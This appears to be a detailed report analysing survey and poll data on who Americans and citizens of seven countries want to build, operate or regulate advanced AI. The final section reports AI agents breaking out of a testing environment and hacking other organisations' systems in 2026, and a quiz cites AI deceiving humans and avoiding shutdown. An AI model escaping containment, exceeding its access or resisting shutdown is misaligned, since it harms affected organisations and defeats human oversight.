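Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as the answer of people who had no opinion or preferred not to give one. This is plausible because the list had no "don't know" option. GovAI's *Appendix C* to the 2018 survey of Americans offers some indirect support. On a different question in that survey, failing to give a substantive answer correlated with inattention, and choosing "none of the above" was one of the signs the researchers used.

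But someone who distrusted every organisation on the list would have given the same answer. She could still have named the one she trusted most, just as a voter can prefer one of two candidates she dislikes, but many people who distrust all the options would refuse to say they trust one of them most.

Other surveys suggest that such distrust was common. Fathom (2025), a US AI governance non-profit, surveyed 2,036 Americans in August and September 2025. Only 35% trusted the federal government to govern AI effectively and appropriately, and 50% trusted technology companies. Just 43% were confident that the two could work together to regulate AI, so many may also have doubted a public-private partnership.

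*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette's full report on the Future of Life Institute's survey, supports both readings. When the firm asked whom people trusted most for guidance on AI safety, one in five trusted nobody. This answer was more common among people who had never used AI (35%) and people who said they knew nothing about it (31%), which is consistent with a lack of opinion. But it was also more common among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact (30%) and those who did best in a quiz on what AI can do (26%). It seems unlikely that most people in these last two groups had never thought about the matter.

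Some respondents may have trusted an organisation that was not on Sargent and colleagues' list. The list had no separate option for scientists, universities or non-profits, even though the earlier question on monitoring mentioned a non-profit as a possible overseer. In Fathom's survey, 56% trusted independent experts to govern AI.

Others may have chosen "none of the above" because they thought nobody should operate such systems. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 17% of adults said that AI as capable as human experts should never be developed, and 30% said the same of superhuman AI.

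The survey's implications for legitimacy depend on which reading is right. If most of these respondents had no opinion, it makes sense to exclude them and say that partnerships had majority support among people with a view. The ranking could still easily change, because more than a fifth of the public had yet to decide. But if most of them distrusted every organisation on offer, excluding them would remove the people most likely to object. The most common position among Americans would then be that none of these organisations should be trusted with advanced AI, and this objection would apply to a multinational partnership as much as to a private firm.

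Respondents who chose this answer probably held several of these views, in unknown proportions. Future surveys could distinguish them by offering "I don't know", "I don't trust any of these" and "nobody should operate such systems" as separate answers.

### How attitudes predicted the choice

Sargent and colleagues also examined what kinds of people gave each answer. They used a multinomial logit regression, a statistical model for choices between several options, with "none of the above" as the baseline for comparison. Their table has coefficients for the other six answers, and they interpret a positive coefficient as a greater tendency to choose that answer over "none of the above".

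For the multinational partnership, the model is

ln(*P*(multinational) / *P*(none of the above)) = −3.646 + 0.208 × *monitoring* + 0.162 × *US leadership* − 0.046 × *concern about China* + terms for age, income and sex

where *P* is the probability of an answer and the three attitudes are ratings out of 10. The ratio of the two probabilities is the odds of choosing the partnership over "none of the above". Because the left side is a logarithm, an extra point on a rating multiplies the odds by a fixed amount.

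If two women of the same generation and income differ only in how important they consider monitoring, and one rates it 6 and the other 10, the four-point difference adds 4 × 0.208 = 0.832 to the right side of the equation. The second woman's odds are therefore e^0.832, or about 2.3, times the first woman's.

This does not make her 2.3 times as likely to choose the partnership. Suppose that among people like the first woman, one chooses the partnership for every two who choose "none of the above". The odds are then 0.5, and 33% of those who give one of these two answers choose the partnership. Among people like the second woman, the odds are 2.3 times as high, or about 1.15, and the share is 53%.

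The same calculation works for the other answers. Four more points of concern about China becoming the world leader in AI add 4 × 0.135 = 0.54 for the US government, which multiplies the odds of choosing it over "none of the above" by about 1.7. The next table shows the effect of four extra points on each rating, with an asterisk beside estimates that chance could easily explain.

| Odds of choosing this over "none of the above" | Importance of monitoring AI | Importance of US leadership | Concern about Chinese leadership |
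|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | × 2.3 | × 1.9 | × 0.8* |
| Public-private partnership | × 1.1* | × 2.7 | × 1.2* |
| US government | × 1.6 | × 2.5 | × 1.7 |
| Private firms | × 0.7 | × 2.0 | × 1.5 |
| Foreign government | × 0.2 | × 2.6 | × 1.6* |
| No oversight necessary | × 0.3 | × 2.9 | × 1.0* |

People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership or the US government, and less likely to choose private firms. Sargent and colleagues suggest that people see a multinational partnership as particularly good at oversight, but the regression cannot confirm this explanation.

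Concern about China is associated with choosing the US government or private firms. Sargent and colleagues conclude that tensions with China may have to ease before Americans accept control by institutions outside the US, but the model does not clearly show that people worried about China were less likely to choose a multinational partnership than "none of the above". The conclusion depends more on how the partnership compares with the US government. Their coefficients differ by 0.135 − (−0.046) = 0.181 per point of concern, so four more points roughly double the odds of choosing the US government over the partnership. The published table does not show how much of this difference could be due to chance.

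In the column on US leadership, people who thought it important for the US to lead were more likely to choose every answer other than "none of the above". Those answers included a foreign government, which seems inconsistent with wanting US leadership. One explanation is that low ratings of the importance of US leadership partly reflect a lack of interest in AI, and that uninterested people chose "none of the above". This supports Sargent and colleagues' reading. The column on monitoring fits that explanation less well. Other things being equal, people who chose "none of the above" considered monitoring about as important as those who chose a public-private partnership did, and more important than those who chose private firms did, even if many of them did not know who should do it.

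Answers also varied by age, income and sex. The odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above" were about 2.6 times as high for men as for women, and 2.9 times as high in households with incomes of at least $100,000 as in those below $25,000. Millennials' odds of choosing private firms were nearly eight times those of Generation Z, the youngest adults. The model did not include political party, education or familiarity with AI, any of which could account for some of these associations. Even if none of the factors mattered, about three of the model's 60 coefficients, not counting intercepts, would be statistically significant by chance at the usual threshold.

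### Wanting the US to lead and others to share control

The survey that found support for partnerships also found that most respondents thought US leadership in AI was important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that, when asked how important it was for the US to be "the world leader in AI development and use", 72% answered 6 or more out of 10, including 37% who answered 10. Another 15% gave a rating below 5. Asked about Chinese leadership in AI, 72% rated their concern 6 or higher. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 22% of Americans said US leadership in AI was not too important or not at all important.

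These views conflict less than they might seem to. A country can lead the world in developing AI without deciding alone how everyone uses it. An American might want American companies to build the best models and also want allies to have a say in how the companies run them.

RAND describes the results as aligned with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The survey did not ask about anything that strong. A country can lead the world with a rival close behind, whereas unchallenged dominance would make the US close to being the only leader. Someone who rated US leadership 10 out of 10 could well have objected to such dominance.

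The two results may also come partly from different people. If 36% of respondents chose a partnership, as few as 8% could have both done so and rated US leadership 6 or more, since 72% gave that rating. The regression suggests that the overlap was larger, because people who valued US leadership were more likely to choose a multinational partnership than "none of the above". They leaned slightly more towards the US government: four extra points on US leadership multiplied the odds of choosing the US government by 2.5, compared with 1.9 for a multinational partnership.

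Worry about China was also distinct from enthusiasm for American AI, with a correlation of only 0.56 between the two ratings. After adjusting for sex, education and age, RAND found that people more familiar with AI considered US leadership more important but were no more worried about China. RAND infers that concern about Chinese leadership comes from views of China in general. This is consistent with Pew's finding that trust in a country to regulate AI closely follows general opinion of that country.

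A Gallup survey with SCSP, an American organisation that studies technology and national security, also found that Americans favoured US advancement in AI and that majorities favoured multilateral cooperation in developing it. Even among Republicans, only 19% preferred the US to work independently of its allies.

But none of these questions made people give up one aim for the other. Fathom's *AI Governance*, a report on a spring 2026 survey, notes that polls about broad principles tend to find easy agreement, so Fathom designed its questions around trade-offs. An American who supports both US leadership and a multinational partnership might change her mind if she learned that the partnership could order an American company to stop training a model. A conjoint experiment in seven countries provides stronger evidence on such choices.

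### Who should decide whether to build superhuman AI

Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It recruited them through text messages and an online panel and weighted the answers to match the national population. The firm says it selected everyone at random and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, but the true uncertainty would be larger if the panel consisted of volunteers.

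Respondents said who should decide whether and how to develop each of two kinds of AI. The survey defined "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI" as systems that greatly exceed the best human performance in almost all intellectual work.

For both, international scientific organisations ranked first, followed by national regulatory agencies, independent scientific organisations and the technology companies developing AI. The Future of Life Institute describes the national agencies as "a very close second" and says that around half of adults favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation.

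National agencies did well here, while the US government had only moderate support in Sargent and colleagues' survey. The difference in role may explain the gap, since deciding whether and how to develop a technology is closer to regulating it than managing and operating it. "National government regulatory agencies" may also sound less political than "the U.S. Government".

An international option did well in both surveys, but one survey offered an international scientific organisation and the other a multinational partnership. The scientific organisation resembles the CERN-like laboratory that machine learning researchers rated highly in 2019, and people may like it as much for being scientific as for being international. The partnership might be run by diplomats or defence ministries.

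### Differences by knowledge of AI

The survey included a 16-question quiz about what AI can already do. Bryson Gillette classed 24% of respondents as having high knowledge (at least 12 correct answers), 61% as moderate (8 to 11) and 15% as low (7 or fewer). The table shows each group's two most popular choices of who should decide.

| Knowledge of AI | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
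| High | International scientific organisations, then independent scientific organisations | International scientific organisations, then independent scientific organisations |
| Moderate | International scientific organisations, then national regulatory agencies | National regulatory agencies, then international scientific organisations |
| Low | Technology companies, then international scientific organisations | Technology companies, then national regulatory agencies |

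The data do not show that people lose trust in AI companies as they learn more about AI. The low-knowledge group was younger than average, and 78% of its members had no college degree, so age or education could explain the difference. The group also had only about 300 members, which gives a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points. Careless respondents may also have affected the results, since someone who clicks at random will do badly on a quiz and may choose any answer to the other questions.

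Other measures of experience with AI showed the opposite pattern. People who used AI often, worked in technology or described their own knowledge as advanced were more open than others to technology companies being involved. Among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, as did 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning. These people may know more about AI than the quiz measured, may be overconfident, or may have a financial interest in the industry.

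The quiz may have produced some of the pattern. Its correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and that it can already act to avoid being shut down. People who believe this have reason to worry about the companies building AI, so a high score partly reflects belief in AI's dangers as well as general knowledge of the technology. This may help explain why 71% of high scorers, but only 45% of low scorers, thought expert-level AI should never be developed or should have to wait until it was proven safe and controllable.

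### The sponsor and the descriptions

The Future of Life Institute wants governments to restrict advanced AI. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) announced the institute's campaign to prohibit superintelligence and cited polling evidence that Americans do not want it. An organisation with this goal can commission an honest poll, but it has an incentive to choose questions likely to help its case and emphasise the most helpful answers.

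A clear example of selective emphasis is the claim in the institute's summary that only 5% of Americans support the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". That is the share who wanted companies to develop the technology "as quickly as possible". Respondents could also choose development through normal business processes, which arguably describes the status quo better. Counting both answers, Bryson Gillette puts support at 17% for expert-level AI and 16% for superhuman AI, which are still small minorities but more than three times as large.

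Bryson Gillette also published results that were less convenient for the institute. For instance, 83% of respondents thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 60% thought competing with other countries was.

The descriptions that respondents read are harder to assess. The one for expert-level AI listed seven abilities, such as running multi-year business plans and doing original research without human guidance. It named four companies trying to build such systems and said supporters expected many benefits while critics warned of significant risks. The description of superhuman AI mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". It also said many researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

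Without some description, many people would have answered with a chatbot in mind. But respondents who had just read that machines may soon outmanoeuvre human organisations were no longer typical of the public, so their answers show what people think after reading that text. If the questionnaire followed the order of the published report, they had also rated a series of risks before saying who should decide, including human extinction and the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology. Rating those risks might have made them less willing to choose a technology company.

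Bryson Gillette reports no comparison with people who read a different description or none, so the size of any effect the description had is unknown. The question also assumed that some body should decide whether to develop advanced AI at all. Respondents who thought companies should be free to build what they like could choose "technology companies", but only by accepting that there should be a decision-maker.

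## What citizens of seven countries choose when they must trade off

Americans who told pollsters they wanted both US leadership in AI and shared control over it did not have to choose between the two. In December 2025, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran an experiment that made people choose between aims like these. It had 14,239 respondents, about 2,000 each from Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. They came from the online panels of Dynata, which also supplied respondents for the 47-country survey, and the samples had quotas for age, gender and education. Lundgren and Tallberg published the results in a July 2026 preprint, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

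### One choice between two proposals

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. In an example from marginaleffects' *Conjoint experiments*, respondents play immigration officials and decide which of two immigrants to admit. The researchers vary the immigrants' characteristics at random, so those with a degree and those without are alike on average in every other respect. If respondents admit graduates more often, the degree must be the reason.

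Lundgren and Tallberg used AI regulation proposals instead of immigrants. Each proposal had three features, each with two possible versions. The table shows one of the choices from their supplement, with the row labels shortened.

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Its developers would be | government authorities | technology firms |
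| It would regulate AI at the | national level | international level |

Neither proposal offers both safety and international rules, so a respondent who wants both must give one up. If she chooses the first proposal, nobody can tell from that choice alone whether she wanted safety, trusts governments more than companies, or prefers national rules. But each respondent made nine such choices, and the proposals combined features at random, so the influence of each feature can be measured across the whole sample.

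Three of the nine choices concerned AI in the workplace, three in policing and three in warfare. Respondents also rated every proposal from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support"). They had first read that regulation by technology firms meant self-regulation and that international rules meant rules "agreed internationally by many countries". The experiment was therefore clearly about regulating AI, unlike the 2018 question about "managing" it.

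### How to read the results

The main results are marginal means, each of which is the percentage of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose, whatever the proposals' other features. If the objective made no difference, the marginal mean for safety would be 50%. Respondents chose about 56% of proposals whose objective was safety and 44% of those whose objective was innovation, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. They also favoured government over firms and international over national rules, but by only 2.9 points in each case.

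These gaps understate how often people chose one version over the other when offered both, because the two proposals in a choice often shared the same version. The survey software never paired identical proposals, so each of the eight possible proposals had seven possible rivals, three of which had the same objective. The objective therefore could not affect the result in three sevenths of the choices, or about 43%.

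In an example with 700 choices, 300 are between proposals with the same objective. Half of those 300 are between two safety proposals, so respondents inevitably choose 150 safety proposals and reject 150. The other 400 choices are between safety and innovation. If respondents choose safety in 61% of these, that adds 244 safety proposals. In total, they choose safety 394 times out of 700, a marginal mean of 56%, and innovation 306 times, or 44%.

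Working backwards from the published gap gives the share of direct contests that safety won. If that share is *p*,

0.57 × (2*p* − 1) = gap

A gap of 0.125 gives a *p* of about 61%. (The preprint's text rounds the gap to 12 points, which gives 60.5%.) By the same arithmetic, international proposals won about 52.6% of contests with national ones, and government won about 52.5% of contests with firms. Lundgren and Tallberg do not report these percentages, but they follow from the published figures.

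Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, argues that the usual measure of a feature's effect is a poor measure of preferences, partly because it depends on how often proposals happen to match. This measure is the change in a proposal's chance of winning when one feature changes, which in this experiment equals the gap between two marginal means. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, recommend marginal means for comparing groups, because the usual measure can make groups look more or less alike depending on which version of a feature is the baseline. With only two versions of each feature, the two measures contain almost the same information.

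Neither measure shows how many people prefer each option. If international proposals win 52.6% of their contests, that does not mean 52.6% of people prefer international rules. Suppose four people out of ten always choose the international proposal. The other six slightly prefer national rules but care more about safety, so they choose the national proposal only 55% of the time. International proposals would win 67% of the contests even though most of the group prefers national rules. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) gives the same warning about its own conjoint experiment. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the average effect as a meaningful way to combine individual preferences, but an average this close to 50% cannot show which side has the majority.

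### How solid the smaller effects are

Chance is very unlikely to explain either of the 2.9-point gaps, since the survey covered 256,302 proposals and the margins of error are only about 0.9 points. But other features of the survey had effects at least as large.

Respondents chose the first proposal on the screen 55.8% of the time and the second 44.2%, a gap of nearly 12 points. Position influenced them about four times as much as whether governments or firms would write the rules. This suggests that many people were not weighing the proposals carefully, but it does not bias the results, because every version of every feature appeared equally often in each position. About 39% of respondents also failed a hard attention check, in which a question about their news sources contained an instruction to ignore the question and select only radio and TikTok. The preferences were slightly stronger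 among people who passed, so careless answers probably weakened the effects a little.

The order of the topics is a more serious problem for the preference for government. That preference was 4.0 points stronger in the second set of three choices than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third. Since it averaged 2.9 points overall, it must have been only about 0.6 points in the first set, which is practically nothing. The preference for international rules rose from about 2 points in the first set to about 5 in the third. People may have needed practice before they noticed these features, in which case the later answers are better. Or reading about one worrying use of AI after another may have made them want more oversight. The preference for safety did not clearly depend on the order.

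### Differences between countries

The next table gives the gaps in percentage points. A negative number means respondents preferred the second option in the column's heading, and an asterisk marks gaps that chance could easily explain. Multiplying a gap by 7/8 and adding 50 gives the percentage of direct contests that the first option won.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
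|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

When asked to choose between safety and innovation, people chose safety about 69% of the time in the UK but only 51% in China. Lundgren and Tallberg say that citizens in all seven countries prefer safety, and that only China's result was not statistically significant. But according to the figures in their supplement, India's also fell just short of significance. Both results are significant without the survey weights.

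The weights matter most in India, South Africa and the UK, where too few people with little education took part. To compensate, the weighting counts some respondents there about 16 or 17 times as much as the average respondent. By a standard approximation, this uneven weighting makes the Indian and South African samples about as informative as 300 equally weighted people each, instead of 2,000. The margins of error are around 3 points for these two countries and about 1.5 for the US, China and Germany.

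Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred that government, rather than technology firms, write the rules. The preference was strongest in China, where respondents chose government about 59% of the time when it was an option, although they may also have felt that this was a safer answer. Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private regulators where the state is less able to govern complex technology, and they apply this explanation to South Africa too. But the South African preference for firms could be due to chance, and in both countries the preference appeared only in the choices about the workplace.

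International rules were more popular than national ones in five of the seven countries. They were most popular in South Africa, where respondents chose them in 56% of the comparisons in which they appeared. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, choosing them about 53.5% of the time. This is compatible with the 47-country survey, in which majorities in every country supported international law on AI, because respondents to that survey could support international rules without giving up national ones.

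Americans were almost exactly balanced between national and international rules. This could mean that few of them cared about the difference, or that large groups with opposing preferences cancelled each other out. *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably*, a Pew Research Center analysis by Fagan and Armeli (2026), makes the second explanation plausible, since it found that 76% of American liberals and 35% of conservatives view the United Nations favourably. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made little difference across the seven countries combined, but they measured ideology with questions about incomes, public ownership and welfare, which may not capture a dispute over sovereignty.

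They also suggest that people in the US and China are less willing to accept international rules because their countries dominate AI. Two countries are too few to establish this. The 3-point difference between the American and British results is also within the margin of error. China differs from the other six countries in many ways besides its strength in AI, including its political system.

### Workplace, policing and warfare

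Before each set of choices, respondents read a short text with examples, potential benefits and concerns. The workplace text mentioned AI replacing staff in call centres and warehouses. The policing text included facial recognition in public spaces, and the warfare text included attack drones and missile systems that need little or no human oversight.

The preference for safety hardly varied between these topics, at 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. The preference for government varied more, at 4.6 points for policing, 3.4 for warfare and only 0.6 for the workplace, a figure that could be due to chance. People may see a company's use of AI on its own staff as partly the company's business, whereas the police and armed forces already belong to the state.

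International rules had a lead of 5.0 points for warfare, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. This would make sense if people want international rules for problems that cross borders, since a country that restricts its own drones gains little protection from other countries' drones. But international proposals on warfare won only about 54% of their contests. Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for military AI, and Americans had no clear preference.

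### Confidence in governments, companies and the UN

After the experiment, respondents rated their general confidence in their own government, technology companies and the United Nations on a seven-point scale. The questions did not mention AI. Lundgren and Tallberg report that trust in technology companies was generally higher than trust in government, especially in India and South Africa. They chart the answers on governments and companies by country but do not give the averages, and they report no country results for the UN.

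Across the seven countries, people tended to have more confidence in technology companies than in their government, but still slightly preferred the government to write the rules for AI. Even people with high confidence in technology companies leaned slightly towards government. People who trusted their government more preferred government rules more strongly. Confidence in either institution had no clear association with whether people thought AI needed regulation.

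Better-off respondents differed more sharply from others. The 1,632 people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job had an 8.6-point stronger preference for government over firms than people with none of these, and an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety. Officials and executives who judge public opinion by their own acquaintances could therefore overestimate how much other people want the government to write the rules, and underestimate how much they want safety to come first.

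Fagan and Armeli provide recent figures on general opinion of the UN, though not confidence in it, for six of the seven countries. The interviews took place between February and May 2026. The last column repeats the preference for international AI rules from the experiment.

| Country | Favourable view of the UN | Unfavourable view of the UN | International over national AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
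| Germany | 66% | 32% | 4.2 points |
| United Kingdom | 65% | 33% | 3.4 points |
| United States | 54% | 43% | 0.4 points* |
| South Africa | 49% | 38% | 7.0 points |
| Brazil | 47% | 37% | 4.6 points |
| India | 40% | 18% | 5.4 points |

India's low figure is mostly due to the 41% who gave no opinion. Among Indians with an opinion, about 69% were favourable, slightly more than among Germans. Views of the UN had worsened since 2025 by 8 points in South Africa and 3 points in the US.

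Views of the UN do not explain which countries preferred international AI rules. Americans viewed the UN slightly more favourably than South Africans did, yet South Africans had the strongest preference for international rules and Americans had no preference for them. Lundgren and Tallberg found that individuals with more confidence in the UN preferred international rules only slightly more than others did. Rules agreed by "many countries" need not involve the UN.

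*Demanding Results* (Kennish and Chennells, 2025) reports on a 2025 poll for the Rockefeller Foundation that covered 34 countries, including China. Across all 34, 58% of people trusted the UN, according to Devex's *Public backs global cooperation as trust in institutions falters*, but this overall figure is weak evidence about China. Focaldata's *Landmark survey reveals strong but fragile global support for cooperation* (2025) reports that 55% wanted their country to cooperate on global challenges even if it meant compromising on national interests. This rose to 75% if cooperation was proven to solve global problems. The seven-country experiment gave participants no information about whether national or international rules would work, and such information might have changed their answers more than whether the rules were national or international did.

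### Whether the major powers are out of step with citizens

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the governance of AI is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". They describe the EU's approach as combining safety, government authority and international cooperation, the most popular of the eight possible combinations. They associate the US with the least popular one, which combines innovation, self-regulation by firms and national rules. In their view, China matches public preferences on government authority but less so on the other two features.

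The claim is fairly convincing for the US, but mainly because of safety. If the three effects add up, as the supplement suggests they roughly do, Americans would choose the EU-like proposal over the US-like one about 68% of the time. Safety accounts for nearly 15 of the 18 points above an even split. Government authority adds between 2 and 3 points, and international rules add almost nothing. Americans may disagree with their country's policy of putting innovation first, but the experiment gives no evidence that they object to having national rather than international rules.

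A direct question gave a similar result on safety. In March 2025, 62% of American voters wanted strict rules to make AI safe and fair even if they slowed innovation, and 20% preferred fewer rules, according to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that citizens in a separate six-country survey were much less enthusiastic about deregulation than their governments.

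Chinese policy differs from the average preference across the seven countries. But Chinese respondents favored national rules and government authority, and showed little preference between safety and innovation, so there is little evidence that China's approach is out of step with its own citizens on these three features.

The UK may be a better example than China of a government at odds with its public, though it is not one of the three powers in the argument. British respondents had the strongest preference for safety. The governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. *Great public expectations*, an opinion piece by Imogen Parker, points out that Labour had yet to propose a bill around the time of the experiment, 18 months after its election. Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which argues that AI should have to be safe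 before companies can sell it.

On average, people mildly supported even the least popular combination. The figures in the supplement imply average ratings of about 4.8 for the EU-like proposal and 4.5 for the US-like one, on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. Lundgren and Tallberg warn that unpopular approaches may provoke resistance and weaken compliance, but they did not measure either effect.

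These results concern AI regulation in general. The survey's introduction gave self-driving cars, medical data and factory automation as examples of AI, and none of the choices was about who should build or operate systems that match human experts. The extra support for international rules on warfare might suggest that people want more international control as the dangers grow. If so, China is an exception, and it is one of the two countries whose cooperation such control would need most.

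## US polls during the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that agents from major technology firms also breached the websites of other companies, research institutions and government agencies. That month, more than a thousand AI company employees asked for the means to slow down development, and in September company leaders including Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. OpenAI cancelled the October release of its latest model over safety concerns. President Trump rejected calls for more regulation, and on 29 September several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews.

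If people's trust depends on how organisations behave, these events should have changed it. The best test would be to ask the same question before July and after September. Pollsters did this for a few questions about AI, but apparently not for confidence in AI companies or in federal regulation. Most of the evidence therefore comes from comparing similar questions asked by different pollsters.

### Before the July disclosures

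Between 12 and 15 December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should regulate AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%), and about one in ten thought nobody should. The 4-point gap between the industry and Congress is within the margin of error. The industry's first place also depended on the poll dividing government into three options, which together drew 61%.

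In another Fox News poll, conducted among 1,005 voters on 23–26 January 2026, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and 36% had a great deal of or some confidence. The result had been largely the same since 2023.

Between 17 and 23 February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults from its randomly recruited panel the same two questions it had asked in August 2024. Pew published the survey in June in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The next table shows the share of people who had little or no confidence, using figures from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Each party includes people who lean towards it.

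| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Overall distrust of companies did not change, but Republicans became less distrustful and Democrats more distrustful. This left a 12-point gap between the parties, which had agreed in 2024.

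Opinion of AI itself was also getting worse before the incidents. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Anyone comparing a 2025 poll with one from autumn 2026 could therefore mistake this earlier decline for an effect of the incidents.

On 13–15 May, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults whether they expected US government policy to ensure the appropriate use of AI. 6% thought it certainly would, 26% that it probably would, 47% that it probably would not and 20% that it certainly would not (CBS News, 2026). Because the question was about what policy would achieve, someone who trusted federal regulators but expected Congress to give them no powers would also have answered that it would not. In the same poll, 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power and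 71% thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% must have believed both.

Fox News asked about responsibility again on 15–18 May, this time having 1,002 voters rate each institution separately (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The share who thought each should have "a great deal of responsibility" was 54% for the technology industry, 51% for the federal government and 39% for state governments. The industry's 54% is not directly comparable with its 28% in December, because voters then could name only one regulator, whereas those in May could give responsibility to all three. Voters in May may also have understood "responsibility" to include making their own products safe, which is part of developing AI rather than regulating others.

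In the same poll, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80% put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. Voters split almost evenly on whether the US should coordinate with other countries (51%) or act independently (49%). About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and about six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. This partisan split is further evidence that opposing groups cancelled each other out when Americans chose between national and international rules in the seven-country experiment.

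The last poll before the disclosures came from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania. The center surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in the first round and 68% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first round, 52% wanted the federal government to lead on regulation, 15% preferred the states and 33% were unsure. In Fox's December poll, state governments came slightly ahead of Congress with 26%, but Congress and the president, which were listed separately, had 35% combined.

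### From September to the midterm elections

CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, days after Amodei's call for a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans tended to doubt that AI companies would manage AI responsibly on their own, and wanted companies and the government to share responsibility. More people wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought the US had to develop it faster than China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough about AI's risks.

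The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran their poll on 24–28 September, ending the day before the White House accord. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This question comes closer to advanced AI than any other in these polls. But almost nobody would say that human control is unimportant, so the result is weak evidence of how much regulation people would accept to keep it.

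Two polls followed the accord. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from a randomly recruited panel on 9–13 October. Two thirds thought the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 22% thought it was doing about the right amount, according to ABC's report, published by The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Two thirds also disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 57% of voters said the administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. Neither poll measured trust in the companies to keep to the accord, but evidently the accord did not persuade most people that the government was doing enough.

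In the midterm elections on 3 November, opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local votes on the issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that, in exit polls, more than half of voters said data centres were a major factor and most thought AI did more harm than good. However, Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal found in a post-election poll that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

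The two results on voting are compatible because a voter can consider many issues major factors but only one the most important. People may oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills, so voting against one does not necessarily mean they distrust the company that would use it.

### Whether opinion changed after July

The table sets the closest available figures from before and after the disclosures side by side.

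| Opinion | Before | After | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts neither party on AI | About half (ABC/Post/Ipsos, April 2026) | 49% (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October) | Yes |
| Fears that people will lose control of AI | 67% (Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025) | 62% (Reuters/Ipsos, October) | Similar |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | 68% (Annenberg, June–July 2026) | Two thirds (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October) | No |
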